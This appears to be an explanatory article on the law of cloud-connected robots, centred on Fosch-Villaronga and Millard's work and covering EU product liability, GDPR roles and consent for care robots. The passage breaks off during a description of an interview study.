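# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and Christopher Millard on the law of cloud-connected robots

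## What is cloud robotics, and what did Fosch-Villaronga and Millard ask about it?

Cloud robotics is the use of remote computing, data and storage services to help operate a robot. The robot has its own motors and sensors, but some of the software that controls it runs on remote servers, which it reaches over the internet. In work that began at Queen Mary University of London in 2018, the lawyers Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and Christopher Millard asked how European law should govern such robots. They considered the robot together with its software, the remote services, and the companies and people behind them.

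### How a robot uses remote computers

A cloud-connected robot records its surroundings with cameras, microphones or a laser scanner and sends some of that data to a server. Software on the server recognises an object, updates a map or plans a task, then returns the result or a command, and the robot moves.

Cloud robots vary considerably in how much data they exchange with the cloud. Proia, Simshaw and Hauser (2015), in *Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles*, describe the extreme case, which they call a "thin client". Such a robot sends everything its sensors record to the cloud service, receives instructions, and performs only the calculations that cannot wait, such as those for holding a motor in position or responding to a collision. Most cloud-enabled robots in 2015 used the cloud for only a few functions, such as recognising objects or storing large three-dimensional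 maps.

Designers do this mainly because computers are heavy, cost money and draw power. A robot that does its computing elsewhere can be lighter and cheaper and can run longer on a charge. Proia and colleagues add that remote computing power can sometimes make up for less accurate sensors, and that many machines working in parallel can solve problems too large for one small computer. Robots can also share knowledge, so one that has never encountered a particular kind of door handle can use what another has learned about it. And a company can correct a fault on its own server without sending a technician to anyone's house. But the robot then depends on its connection to the cloud. Engineers whom Proia and colleagues quote warned in 2013 that a robot using the cloud even for basic functions will do nothing at all once it loses that connection.

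### From remote brains to robot models

In the 1990s, before the term "cloud robotics" existed, the Japanese roboticist Masayuki Inaba built "remote-brained" robots, which moved about the laboratory while a separate, larger computer controlled them by radio. Later, networked robots shared data with sensors and other machines around them, but they could use only the computers in the robots and the building. *Design of Cloud Robotic Services for Senior Citizens to Improve Independent Living* (Bonaccorsi, Fiorini and colleagues, 2014) gives this limit as the reason for turning to the cloud. James Kuffner, then a research scientist at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. A year later, engineers from Google and the robot maker Willow Garage presented the concept at Google's developer conference with a two-armed robot called PR2. In Europe, the RoboEarth project set out to build a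 "World Wide Web for robots", and in early 2014 it demonstrated four robots working together to help patients in a hospital.

Robots have since begun using much larger models. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movements. As of 2026, engineers have not settled whether to run these models on the robot or in the cloud, and there are measurements supporting each option.

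Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, compared computers on board the robot, servers close by and servers in the cloud. A smaller on-board computer, with 32 gigabytes of memory, could not hold all the models that a mobile robot needs to map a space, plan, move and handle objects. Larger ones could, but they drained the battery up to 160% faster. When the work moved to a server, a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay cut the accuracy of handling objects by more than 10%, and compressing the video to reduce network load could cut it by nearly 20%. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that delay hurts because the server's answer is based on an earlier camera image, and objects may have moved by the time the answer arrives.

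For finding a route, remote and on-board computing can be almost equally fast. In the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), a navigation model took 196 milliseconds on average with a remote server and 204 on board, though the remote times were less steady, with occasional spikes. A powerful server on the same site was faster in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), with delays up to about three times shorter than with on-board computing. But according to *VLA-HWBench* (2026), newer chips are making on-board operation increasingly feasible, and Google DeepMind built *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* for robots that must work without a connection.

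Whether a robot can leave a function to the cloud depends largely on how fast that function has to be. Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, an overview of computing for robots, puts the ideal response time at 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. A distant server is easily fast enough for deliberation but hardly ever for reflexes. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides the work similarly, assigning the cloud shared maps, fleet scheduling, long-range planning and updates to perception models. So a robot that drives itself entirely with on-board software may still send data to its maker and receive new software from it. The legal questions of 2018 would shrink if robots stopped these exchanges too, but there are few signs of that happening.

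### A care system in Peccioli and Örebro

A care robot helps look after patients, older people, children or people with disabilities, whether or not the law counts it as a medical device. Bonaccorsi and colleagues, from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy and Örebro University in Sweden, built a cloud-connected care robot and tested it in both countries. In Italy they used the DomoCasa Lab in Peccioli, a real two-bedroom apartment in a business incubator. In Sweden they used two flats and a shared laundry at Ängen, a five-storey residential facility in Örebro. The EU's research programme funded the work through the Robot-Era project, with further support from Telecom Italia.

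The robot was a wheeled companion built on a commercial base from the German company MetraLabs. It had a touch screen, speakers and microphones for interacting with residents, and a laser scanner for steering around obstacles. The team also installed two wireless sensor networks around it. The first monitored the home, with switches on the entrance door and windows, motion detectors, sensors for light, temperature and humidity in each room, and water-leak detectors in the bathroom. The second located the residents. Each resident wore a small radio transmitter, and fixed receivers (fifteen in the Italian apartment) measured the strength of its signal.

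None of these devices worked out where anybody was. They passed their readings to a low-cost PC in the home, which sent them on to the cloud, where the team had placed three pieces of software:

- a **localisation module**, which combined the readings into an estimate of each resident's position;
- a **database**, which stored the sensor readings, the positions and the details of each home;
- an **event scheduler**, which decided when the robot should do something and raised alarms.

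To set up a medication reminder, a caregiver entered the drug and the time in Google Calendar. At that time, the scheduler looked up the resident's position in the database and sent the robot a command with the type of service and the destination. The robot planned its own path, drove to the resident, and gave the reminder on its screen and in synthetic speech. The resident responded through an app on the robot's tablet. For home monitoring, the scheduler sent the robot to the resident with a report if the entrance door opened at night or water leaked onto the bathroom or kitchen floor. Authorised people could also open a web page showing the alarms, the conditions in each room and the room each resident was in. The system was meant to let one caregiver look after several people at once, wherever they were.

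The robot controlled its own wheels and avoided obstacles with its own scanner, while the cloud determined when it set off, whom it visited and where it expected to find them. This division of labour matters for the law because a wrong position in the database would send a working robot to the wrong room.

Bonaccorsi and colleagues tested the connection by requesting a resident's position once a second for 24 hours. The round trip took about 40 milliseconds in Peccioli, Italy, and about 135 in Örebro, Sweden, plus about 9 milliseconds of processing. Of a day's 86,400 requests, roughly 420 (0.49%) failed in Peccioli and one or two (0.0018%) in Örebro. The server was in Peccioli, which suggests that distance had little to do with the failures.

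These figures show that the network was quick enough for reminders, but the team did not measure the robot's journey to the resident or whether anyone took the right pill. The "cloud" was a single remote PC that the researchers ran themselves. A company selling the service would probably rent servers from a commercial provider, which would then have access to the data and some influence over the robot.

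### The authors and their papers

Fosch-Villaronga worked on robots before turning to cloud robotics. According to the biography in Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga completed a joint European doctorate in law, science and technology in 2017, then took a postdoctoral post at the University of Twente on the regulation of robots, followed in 2018 by one at Queen Mary on the legal implications of cloud robotics. Fosch-Villaronga moved to Leiden University in January 2019.

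Millard came to cloud robotics from the law of cloud computing. Millard is a professor of privacy and information law and a member of Queen Mary University of London's Cloud Legal Project, which has studied cloud computing law since 2009. The university's list of Millard's publications includes a commentary on the rules for processors in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A processor handles personal data on behalf of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Cloud providers are often processors.

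The two worked together at the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, a "virtual" centre joining lawyers at Queen Mary University of London with computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. Queen Mary's *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre* names Millard and the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft as the centre's leaders and describes its launch in Brussels in April 2014. Microsoft, which funded the centre, is one of the largest sellers of cloud services, so a rule that made cloud providers pay for accidents with robots would affect its business. That is a reason to read closely what the papers say about providers' responsibility, though it is not evidence that the company influenced them.

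Fosch-Villaronga and Millard wrote three of the four texts that came out of this period. The earliest of the four was *Cloud Robotics Law and Regulation*, a working paper in Queen Mary's 2018 series of legal research papers. A revised, fifteen-page version with the same title appeared in September 2019 in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a journal read mostly by engineers. The two abstracts are nearly identical, but the working paper's refers to "legal and regulatory perspectives" in general, while the article's refers only to a European one. The pair also wrote *Loud and Cloud* (2020), a four-page conference paper on human responsibility.

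The remaining text, *Cloud services for robotic nurses?*, deals with robots in healthcare and nursing. Fosch-Villaronga wrote it without Millard, working instead with Heike Felzmann, M. Ramos-Montero and Tobias Mahler, and it appeared at a large robotics conference in Madrid in October 2018. It addresses ethics as well as law and ends with practical advice for engineers.

### Had lawyers overlooked the cloud behind the robot?

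The abstract of *Cloud robotics law and regulation* opens by criticising writers on the law and ethics of robots for concentrating on the robot and largely ignoring the information processing behind it. It adds that writers on cloud computing rarely deal with interactions between humans and machines, which raise concerns of their own. In the Örebro flat, for example, a lawyer who specialises in robots might inspect the machine with the touch screen but overlook the database in Peccioli, while a cloud lawyer might read the terms for the database without considering that an error in it could send a heavy machine down the corridor towards an old person.

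The complaint about robot law is only partly fair, because scholars in that field were writing about cloud-enabled robots by 2012. They argued that a network connection helps a robot make sense of surroundings its designers could not foresee. In their view, this may reduce the danger of unpredictable behaviour, but the risk then moves from the physical world into the virtual one. They were already describing something close to the "growing interdependence" of tangible and virtual elements that Fosch-Villaronga and Millard set out to investigate.

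Proia and colleagues came closer still, at least on privacy. They asked how makers of household cloud robots could comply with the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of standards for handling personal data that dates from a 1973 US government report. They saw a difficulty in complying because a robot in a home has to record its surroundings in great detail, and nobody can tell in advance which data a task will require. Pooling data among robots also means reusing them for other tasks, but under the principles a company should state its purpose when it collects the data. All of this is background information processing, and Proia and colleagues analysed it at length four years before the article appeared. They had also noticed a gap themselves, since little was understood about how consumer privacy standards would affect cloud robots in people's homes.

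Both predecessors, however, use American frameworks and deal with privacy and security. They don't cover injuries caused by a robot, European rules on product safety or the GDPR. The library record for Fosch-Villaronga and Millard's article lists data protection, product safety and human-robot interaction among its subjects, and the abstract adds examples that each involve several companies, devices and cloud services. Neither predecessor had combined these topics under European law. The complaint about cloud law is harder to check, though it carries some weight coming from Millard, who was describing a field that the Cloud Legal Project had been part of for almost a decade.

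## Who is responsible when a cloud-connected robot causes harm?

Someone injured by a self-contained robot can usually start with its manufacturer. If the robot depends on a cloud service, the fault may lie in a server run by a company the injured person has never heard of. In *Cloud robotics law and regulation*, Fosch-Villaronga and Millard call these systems "complex and dynamic ecosystems". The complexity makes it hard to tell whose part failed, and because the system keeps changing, it can be hard even to establish what it consisted of when the accident happened.

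### Many suppliers and a system that keeps changing

Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019), in *“I’ll take care of you,” said the robot*, describe one such ecosystem, a classroom project at Tufts University in the United States. The researchers wanted to measure how building with LEGO in groups affected the social skills of children and adolescents on the autism spectrum. Robots helped the students work together, and a cloud system helped control the robots' behaviour. The ecosystem also had recording and coding systems for collecting data, and separate interfaces for different participants. If one of these robots frightened a child, the cause might be the machine, the cloud software or something a person had entered through an interface.

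A commercial robot can involve even more parties. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of what victims have to prove, lists those who might be liable for a street-cleaning robot, including the final producer, the suppliers of separate AI components such as vision and path planning, the municipality or contractor operating the robot, and anyone who attacks it through a weakness in its software. The defect may also lie in how the components fit together. If a location service reports distances in metres to a robot programmed to use centimetres, each supplier can show that its own part worked as designed.

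A supplier can install a new model on its server overnight, or move the service to another host, without changing how the robot looks. An investigator then needs records of which software was running when the harm occurred, and those records may belong to a company that no longer supplies the service.

Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals argue that European law had no category for cloud-connected robots. They call such a robot "an inseparable mixture of hardware, software, and service" and say that it challenges the concepts of product, producer and defect. The distinction between product and service matters because the producer of a defective product must pay compensation even if it took every care, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness or a broken contract. A person harmed by a cloud robot could therefore have to prove different things depending on whether the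 product or the service failed.

The argument is weaker on the number of producers. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the EU's product liability law for four decades, already allowed an injured person to sue the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, the importer or a company that had put its own brand on the product. If several were liable, the person could claim the full amount from any of them. The directive could therefore be applied to cases with several producers and more than one defect, but it was harder to apply to software, services and anything that changed after the sale.

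### A missed tablet under the 1985 rules

A hypothetical case, loosely based on the system tested in Peccioli and Örebro, shows where those difficulties arise. A care home buys a robot that reminds residents to take their medicines. The maker sells it with a location service from a second company, which rents servers from a third. A year later the location company updates its software, and the new version mixes up two of the building's receivers. That evening a resident with epilepsy is in the kitchen, but the service locates them in the bedroom. The robot gives its reminder in the empty bedroom. The resident forgets the tablet, has a seizure in the night and breaks a hip.

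Under the 1985 directive, the resident must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The broken hip is easy to prove and clearly counts as damage, but the defect is much harder to prove. The directive defines a product as movable things and electricity and doesn't mention software or services, so the location company can argue that it never supplied a product. The robot maker did supply one, but its robot went exactly where the location service sent it.

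The maker also escapes liability if it can show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The faulty update arrived a year after the sale, and the maker did not write it.

The resident's best argument is probably that the robot itself lacked a necessary check. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* holds that a robot must be able to reject cloud commands that arrive too late or breach its safety limits. By similar reasoning, a reminder robot should notice that a room is empty and call a member of staff. This argument avoids the doubt about software because the check belongs in the machine, and it avoids the defence based on timing because the robot would already have lacked the check on the day of sale. But the resident would need an expert to make the argument, and probably the maker's technical records, which the directive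 gives no right to see.

The resident still has to prove causation by showing that a reminder in the kitchen would have led them to take the tablet, and that the tablet would have prevented the seizure. But some of the old rules help the resident. The night staff's failure to check on the resident would not reduce what a liable producer owes, and the producer could not use a contract term to limit its liability to the resident.

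### The same accident under the 2024 directive

The EU has since rewritten these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, makes software a product whether it runs on the device, over the cloud or as a subscription service. It also extends liability to "related services" by treating them as components. A related service is a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The location service fits this definition because the robot cannot find the resident without it, so the resident can claim against both the location company and the robot maker.

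The maker's liability for the service depends on control. A service is within the maker's control if the maker supplies it or agrees to a third party supplying it, as happened here. Making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, isn't enough. If the care home had bought the location service separately and connected it without the maker's agreement, the resident would have had to claim against the location company for its error, but still against the maker for the robot's failure to notice that the room was empty.

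The location company might object that it supplied only information, but this objection would probably fail. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". However, the legislators give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, and supplying a robot with a continuous stream of residents' positions is very similar.

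A more serious dispute is whether a missed reminder makes the robot unsafe or just bad at its job. The European Parliament and Council kept the principle that a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, not if it is merely unfit for use. But they added that when a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court should consider its failure to fulfil that purpose. The resident would argue that a medication reminder for frail people also exists to prevent damage. The maker would argue that it sold a convenience and that the care home remained in charge of the medicines. How the maker advertised the robot could decide the dispute, since a court must consider how a product is presented and the needs of its intended users.

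A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or related services within its control, including updates and machine learning.

The resident also does not have to uncover the technical fault alone. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, which may include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, such as a legal requirement to log its operation, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. Defendants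 can contest all of these presumptions.

These rules deal better with the software than with the resident's behaviour. Logs may show that the robot spoke to an empty bedroom, but not whether the resident would have taken the tablet after hearing the reminder. The legislators give the link between a medicine and a health condition as an example of complex causation, so the presumption could help with the medical question. Technical complexity seems less likely to excuse the resident from producing evidence of ordinary habits, such as having reliably responded to earlier reminders.

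It is unclear whether the company hosting the rented servers also provides a related service. The definition, read literally, seems to include hosting, since the robot cannot find anyone if the servers stop. The legislators excluded internet access by name but did not mention hosting when they discussed related services. The hosting worked in this case, so the company would owe nothing either way, but a court could have to decide the question if the servers themselves failed. The directive also does not harmonise disclosure of evidence by third parties, so if the crucial logs belong to a hosting company outside the lawsuit, the resident must rely on national procedure to obtain them.

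If the internet connection had failed instead, the access provider would not be liable under these rules. The robot maker still might be, because a court can find a product defective if it depends on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection drops. Some requests failed even in the Peccioli test, so a designer could hardly call a lost connection unforeseeable.

### Which rules apply, and to whom

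The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law. Because this is a directive, each member state has to pass national laws to apply it. Care robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules, which allow claims for ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. Courts could therefore apply the old law to cloud robots until late 2036, and for longer in lawsuits already under way by then.

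A software update may bring an older robot under the new rules, but only if it is a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the update must change the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and must also increase the risk or change the nature of the hazard. An update that made a reminder robot dispense pills would probably qualify, but a routine revision of the location software probably would not, even if it contained the error that caused the accident.

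Neither directive makes the care home liable merely for using the robot. The home might count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the machine, modified it substantially or, under the 2024 definition, developed the software for its own use. Otherwise the resident would have to sue it under national law for negligence or breach of contract. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some negligence claims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in certain cases, presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. So the resident has new help in proving a claim against the companies that supplied the robot, but still depends on national rules when suing the home.

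### What the companies can settle by contract

The robot maker, the location company, the hosting company and the care home will normally have contracts with one another. These contracts can set out how accurate the positions must be, who tests an update before it reaches the robots, how long each company keeps its logs and who alerts the others when the service fails. They can also determine who bears the final cost. If the resident recovers full compensation from the robot maker, the maker may have a claim against the location company, and their contract will affect how much the maker gets back.

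Contract terms cannot take away the resident's own claim under product liability law. The European Parliament and Council kept the 1985 rule against such terms. They also allow a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small company whose software it builds into a product, if that software proves defective. If the location company is small enough and has such an agreement, the robot maker may have to bear the whole loss, but the resident can still sue either of them.

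A contract can also increase a company's liability to the resident. When the robot maker agrees to the location company's service, it brings that service within its control and becomes liable for defects in it. Describing the relationship as a loose technical partnership will not help the maker much if it has presented the service as part of its robot.

For the care home, contracts matter more than product liability. The EU rules compensate people, and exclude purely financial loss and damage to property used only for professional purposes. If the robot ruins the home's equipment, or the home has to pay extra night staff while the service is down, the home will have to rely on its contracts and other national law to recover its losses. A large robot company may offer a small care home only standard terms, with a low limit on what the company will pay.

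### Should the robot itself be responsible?

All these claims are against companies. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, as one long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. In a cloud ecosystem, this would help the resident, who would have a single defendant and would not need to work out which of three companies had made the mistake.

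But a robot has no money unless someone provides it. If manufacturers and owners paid into a fund or bought insurance for the robot, they would still bear the cost, and the same insurance could work without making the robot a person. If the fund were too small, personhood might even shield the companies from the rest of the claim. The roboticist Alan Winfield objects to robot personhood in *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*. He accepts that it is reasonable to discuss it in the context of liability, but points out that the report's own code of conduct makes humans the responsible agents, and says that robots should remain artefacts.

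Fosch-Villaronga and Millard made human responsibility the subject of *Loud and Cloud*. Fosch-Villaronga returned to it in *Regulating Healthcare Robot and AI Technologies*, a policy paper that followed a fellowship at KU Leuven in December 2019. The paper argues that the complexity of a robotic ecosystem should not "in itself" be a reason for removing human responsibility, and that neither decisions nor the responsibility for them should shift to a machine that people built. It recommends a framework for healthcare robots that identifies everyone in the ecosystem and their rights and obligations.

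Fosch-Villaronga uses psychology experiments by Levari and colleagues to explain why lawyers are tempted to blame robots. Participants looked for blue dots among purple ones, and as blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. He suggests that policymakers may similarly stretch the idea of responsibility to include robots as direct human actions become rarer, and that they should resist doing so.

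This suggestion is interesting, but it doesn't show that the Parliament made such a mistake. A legislature that proposes a new legal status knows it is extending a category, unlike someone misjudging the colour of a dot. Levari and colleagues also note that some concepts should expand, as when a shopper who finds few yellow bananas starts counting speckled ones as ripe. So the argument needs a separate reason why responsibility should not expand in this way. The better reason is probably practical. People and companies can pay compensation, change a design and keep proper records, while a robot can do these things only if somebody arranges them.

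The number of people involved raises a harder objection to this position. Coeckelbergh (2020), in a keynote published in the same volume as *Loud and Cloud*, agrees that machines cannot be responsible but warns of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to say which of them is responsible, and robots also involve many technologies. In the care home, one engineer may have mislabelled a receiver, another may have approved the update, and a manager may have decided that nobody needed to check the robot's work. Each may have been slightly careless without being to blame for a broken hip.

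Liu and Zawieska (2020), in *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime*, go further and argue that a lack of responsibility is inherent in robotics. In their view, "responsibility" covers several concepts, so a robot can satisfy one and fail another. Designing a robot responsibly is also different from using it responsibly. They still encourage responsible practice at every stage, but propose adding human rights that protect against harm from robots and AI, which would start from the person harmed.

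If Fosch-Villaronga and Millard are right about the bundle, the new product liability rules fill part of the gap. The resident can obtain compensation from a company without identifying anyone at fault, which avoids the problem of many hands. The legislators also say that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But they deliberately left some gaps. A company can avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, although a member state may remove that defence for certain types of product. Countries may set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, but they don't have to.

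Even if humans remain morally responsible in those cases, the resident may receive no compensation. The rights proposed by Liu and Zawieska would raise a similar problem, because a court can enforce a right only if someone has a duty to respect it. For the resident with the broken hip, that duty would probably fall on the same companies, the care home or the state.

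## What happens to patients' data and consent when a care robot uses the cloud?

The logs that would help a resident prove a claim after an accident also record that resident's life. To bring the right reminder to the right room, a care system needs data on who lives there, where they are and which medicines they take, and a cloud-connected system sends that data to computers outside the building. The GDPR governs who may do this and on what grounds. It works best when one organisation is clearly in charge and the person concerned can give or refuse consent, but a care home with a cloud robot may not meet either condition.

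### The nursing-robot paper of 2018

In *Cloud services for robotic nurses?*, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues set out to identify the legal and ethical problems that arise when healthcare, robots and cloud services depend on one another. The paper is a conceptual analysis, seven pages long, and reports no experiment. Its abstract lists six core concerns:

- uncertainty about what data protection law requires;
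- responsibility for unintended harm, spread over several parties;
- transparency and consent, especially for vulnerable users;
- secondary uses of cloud data derived from the robot's activities;
- data security;
- wider social issues.

Most of these issues would also arise with an online store of medical records. Fosch-Villaronga and Millard's claim to have found something distinctive rests on the link between the data and the robot. Suppose a resident of the Örebro flats asks the staff to stop recording their position. An ordinary database would only hold less data, but with the robot the resident would also lose the reminders, because it needs their position to reach them. The claim is less convincing for the social issues. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) worried that robots would displace workers, and a robot with no connection could do that too.

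Because the concerns are so varied, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call for interdisciplinary development and impact assessment. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of data, but a lawyer and an engineer could complete one and still miss something a nurse would notice. For example, the Peccioli robot spoke its reminders aloud, which in a shared lounge could reveal to other residents what someone is being treated for.

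The paper's practical advice suits engineers, since they often decide what a robot records before any lawyer sees it. Two of the paper's authors developed the subject further. *Nothing comes between my robot and me* (Fosch Villaronga, Felzmann and colleagues, 2018) dealt with privacy in robotised healthcare, and a 2019 article on transparency proposed a step-by-step checklist for designers.

### From the sensor to the server

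The tests in Peccioli and Örebro took place before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but a care home running the same system there today would have to comply with it.

The system collects data from the residents' radio transmitters, motion detectors and, in the Italian flat, five carpets and pillows with sensors in them. A signal-strength reading is personal data once somebody can link the transmitter to a resident. Whether it also counts as health data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules, depends on what it reveals. A single position probably reveals nothing about health, but a month of night-time trips to the bathroom might. *A Cloud Robotics Solution to Improve Social Assistive Robots* (Bonaccorsi, Fiorini and colleagues, 2016), a later account of the system, describes residents wearing a microphone so that the robot could recognise spoken requests. Such a microphone can also pick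 up whoever the resident is talking to. A robot without cameras can still collect identifying data. *Data protection and Physical AI*, a July 2026 guide from the law firm CMS, points out that depth sensors and laser scanners record body outlines and ways of walking, from which people can often be re-identified.

The robot needs only the resident's position, which a local computer could perhaps have calculated while keeping the raw readings in the building. Bonaccorsi and colleagues instead sent all the readings to a cloud server and did the calculation there, so that they could add homes and users by adding records to a database. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but under the GDPR an organisation should process no more data than its purpose needs, and the care home would have to justify sending all the readings.

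The home would also need a legal basis for processing the resident's data. CMS accepts a resident's contract for the service as a basis for the processing that the service needs. Health data require a further condition, which may be explicit consent or the provision of health or social care by professionals with a duty of secrecy. So the home might lawfully run the reminders without relying on consent under the GDPR, although it would still be wrong to put a robot in someone's bedroom without asking. In an emergency, the robot could send a picture of a fallen, unresponsive resident to protect that person's life, but according to CMS, this would not justify the continuous filming beforehand.

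The care home would normally be the controller, and the company running the location service would be its processor. If the resident bought the robot privately, the maker would usually be the controller for any processing in its cloud. The resident would have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activity.

The Swedish data went to Peccioli without leaving the EU, so the rules on transfers outside the EU would not apply. It is less clear whether they would apply to the medication entries in Google Calendar. A drug linked to a named resident is health data under almost any interpretation. If Google handled the entry outside the EU, the transfer would need a safeguard, such as an official decision that the other country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. The same would apply if a technician outside the EU looked through a robot's camera during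 remote maintenance. National law may add other duties. In Germany, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Data Protection*, some state hospital laws have extra requirements for patient data, and health professionals who disclose patients' secrets may be committing a crime.

The home must carry out an impact assessment before processing starts if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The GDPR's examples include large-scale processing of health data and large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places. Two flats and a laundry would hardly count as large-scale, but a company serving a hundred care homes would probably have to do an assessment. CMS regards an assessment as the norm for mobile robots in shared spaces, because the technology is new. Even a small home would be unwise to skip it, given how closely this system tracks frail people.

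### Is the cloud provider only a processor?

If the system ran on rented servers, the company hosting it would also need a role under the GDPR. EU data protection authorities have treated cloud providers as processors since 2012, and the European Data Protection Board confirmed this view in guidelines in 2020 and a report in 2023. *Re-thinking the Allocation of Roles Under the GDPR* explains the reasoning before arguing against it. On this view, the customer decides what the data are for and chooses the provider and service. The provider passively supplies computing power and may not even know whether the encrypted files on its machines contain personal data. The article cites scholars including Millard for the passive role. He wrote a 2021 book chapter on the subject with Dimitra Kamarinou and Felicity Turton.

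The article's main objection rests on the legal definition of a controller as the party that determines the purposes "and means" of processing. Legislators debated whether to include the word "means" and kept it. The Board itself says that only the controller may decide the essential means, such as which data to process, about whom, for how long and who receives them, while a processor may influence practical matters like hardware and detailed security. The article argues that large public cloud providers, with their standardised services, control some of the essential means of storage. If so, the customer is answerable for decisions it did not make, and the provider should be a joint controller.

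Some decisions of the EU's Court of Justice support this. In a 2014 case about Google's search engine, the court held that it did not matter whether a company knew the data were personal. It later held that a controller need not have access to the data. Joint controllers also don't need equal influence or a common plan. Under the Board's guidelines, it is enough that their decisions complement each other and that the processing could not happen without both.

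The article deals only with storage in public clouds, so its argument does not transfer directly to a server that calculates where residents are. Such a server normally needs readable data, which weakens the argument that the provider is unaware of what the data contains. But the care home and the robot maker choose the sensors, the residents and probably how long the system keeps the residents' positions. A company that only rents out the machines may decide none of this. The case for joint control is stronger if the company sells a ready-made location service whose sensors and storage period the care home cannot change.

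Today a resident who wants to see or delete their data goes to the care home, which is the controller, and the cloud provider helps the home answer as its processor. If the two were joint controllers, the main change for the resident would be that they could go to either. The provider would also need its own legal basis and would have to agree with the home who does what, and the resident would be entitled to know the essentials of that agreement. Compensation would change less, because a processor that breaks its own duties or ignores the controller's instructions is already liable under the GDPR. A possible disadvantage is that a host that holds only encrypted data cannot easily answer a resident's request, and most residents would probably rather it didn't learn who they are. In July 2026 CMS still treated the company behind a robot's cloud service as a processor, as long as it does not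 use the data for its own purposes.

### Consent from people who cannot easily give it

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Robots and Transparency*, take their conditions for consent from medical ethics. The person must be able to decide, be free from coercion, receive understandable information, have a chance to take it in and then actively agree. These conditions are harder to meet with a robot than with an ordinary website, because people tend to treat robots as living beings and may not suspect that the friendly machine is collecting data or that other companies supply part of what it does.

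A person with dementia may be unable to decide whether to consent. A caregiver in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* would then ask a family member, but relatives do not necessarily have the legal power to consent for the person. The GDPR has special rules for children's consent to online services but none for adults who have lost capacity, so whether a relative can consent depends on national law. Capacity also changes over time, and a resident who agreed to the robot in spring may not remember in autumn why it comes into the room.

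*Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) recommends "dynamic consent", which lets people make finer choices than a single signature allows, such as permitting only certain types of research. They could also change what happens to data already in the archive, and guardians or caregivers would have access where the user has diminished autonomy. This would suit someone who changes their mind, but it helps less once a person can no longer form a view, and giving guardians access adds another person watching the user. The paper also raises the question of whether family should see data from a healthcare setting before an outside care provider does.

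Visitors usually haven't consented to a robot collecting their data. In a hospital trial described in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024), the researchers avoided this problem by working in a closed room, where the robot saw and heard only people who had signed a form. A care home can't do that in its corridors. CMS thinks that bystanders cannot realistically consent and that the operator must rely on its legitimate interests, weighed against theirs. The operator's case is stronger if the robot processes images on board, removes identities before storing anything and deletes the stored data soon afterwards. A sign or a light on the robot can show that it is recording. But legitimate interests alone are not enough for health data, so recording a visitor talking about their own illness would be much harder to justify.

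### Accepting the whole robot or none of it

Even someone who understands everything may have no real choice. For *Balancing personalization and privacy* (2026), a study hosted by Leiden University, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and developers of social robots for older people. They sought a mix of genders, regions and jobs, and recruited through their own contacts, robotics conferences and recommendations. About half of the participants worked in companies and half in research, and 15 had technical backgrounds. The interviews averaged 49 minutes, and the team coded the transcripts to identify themes.

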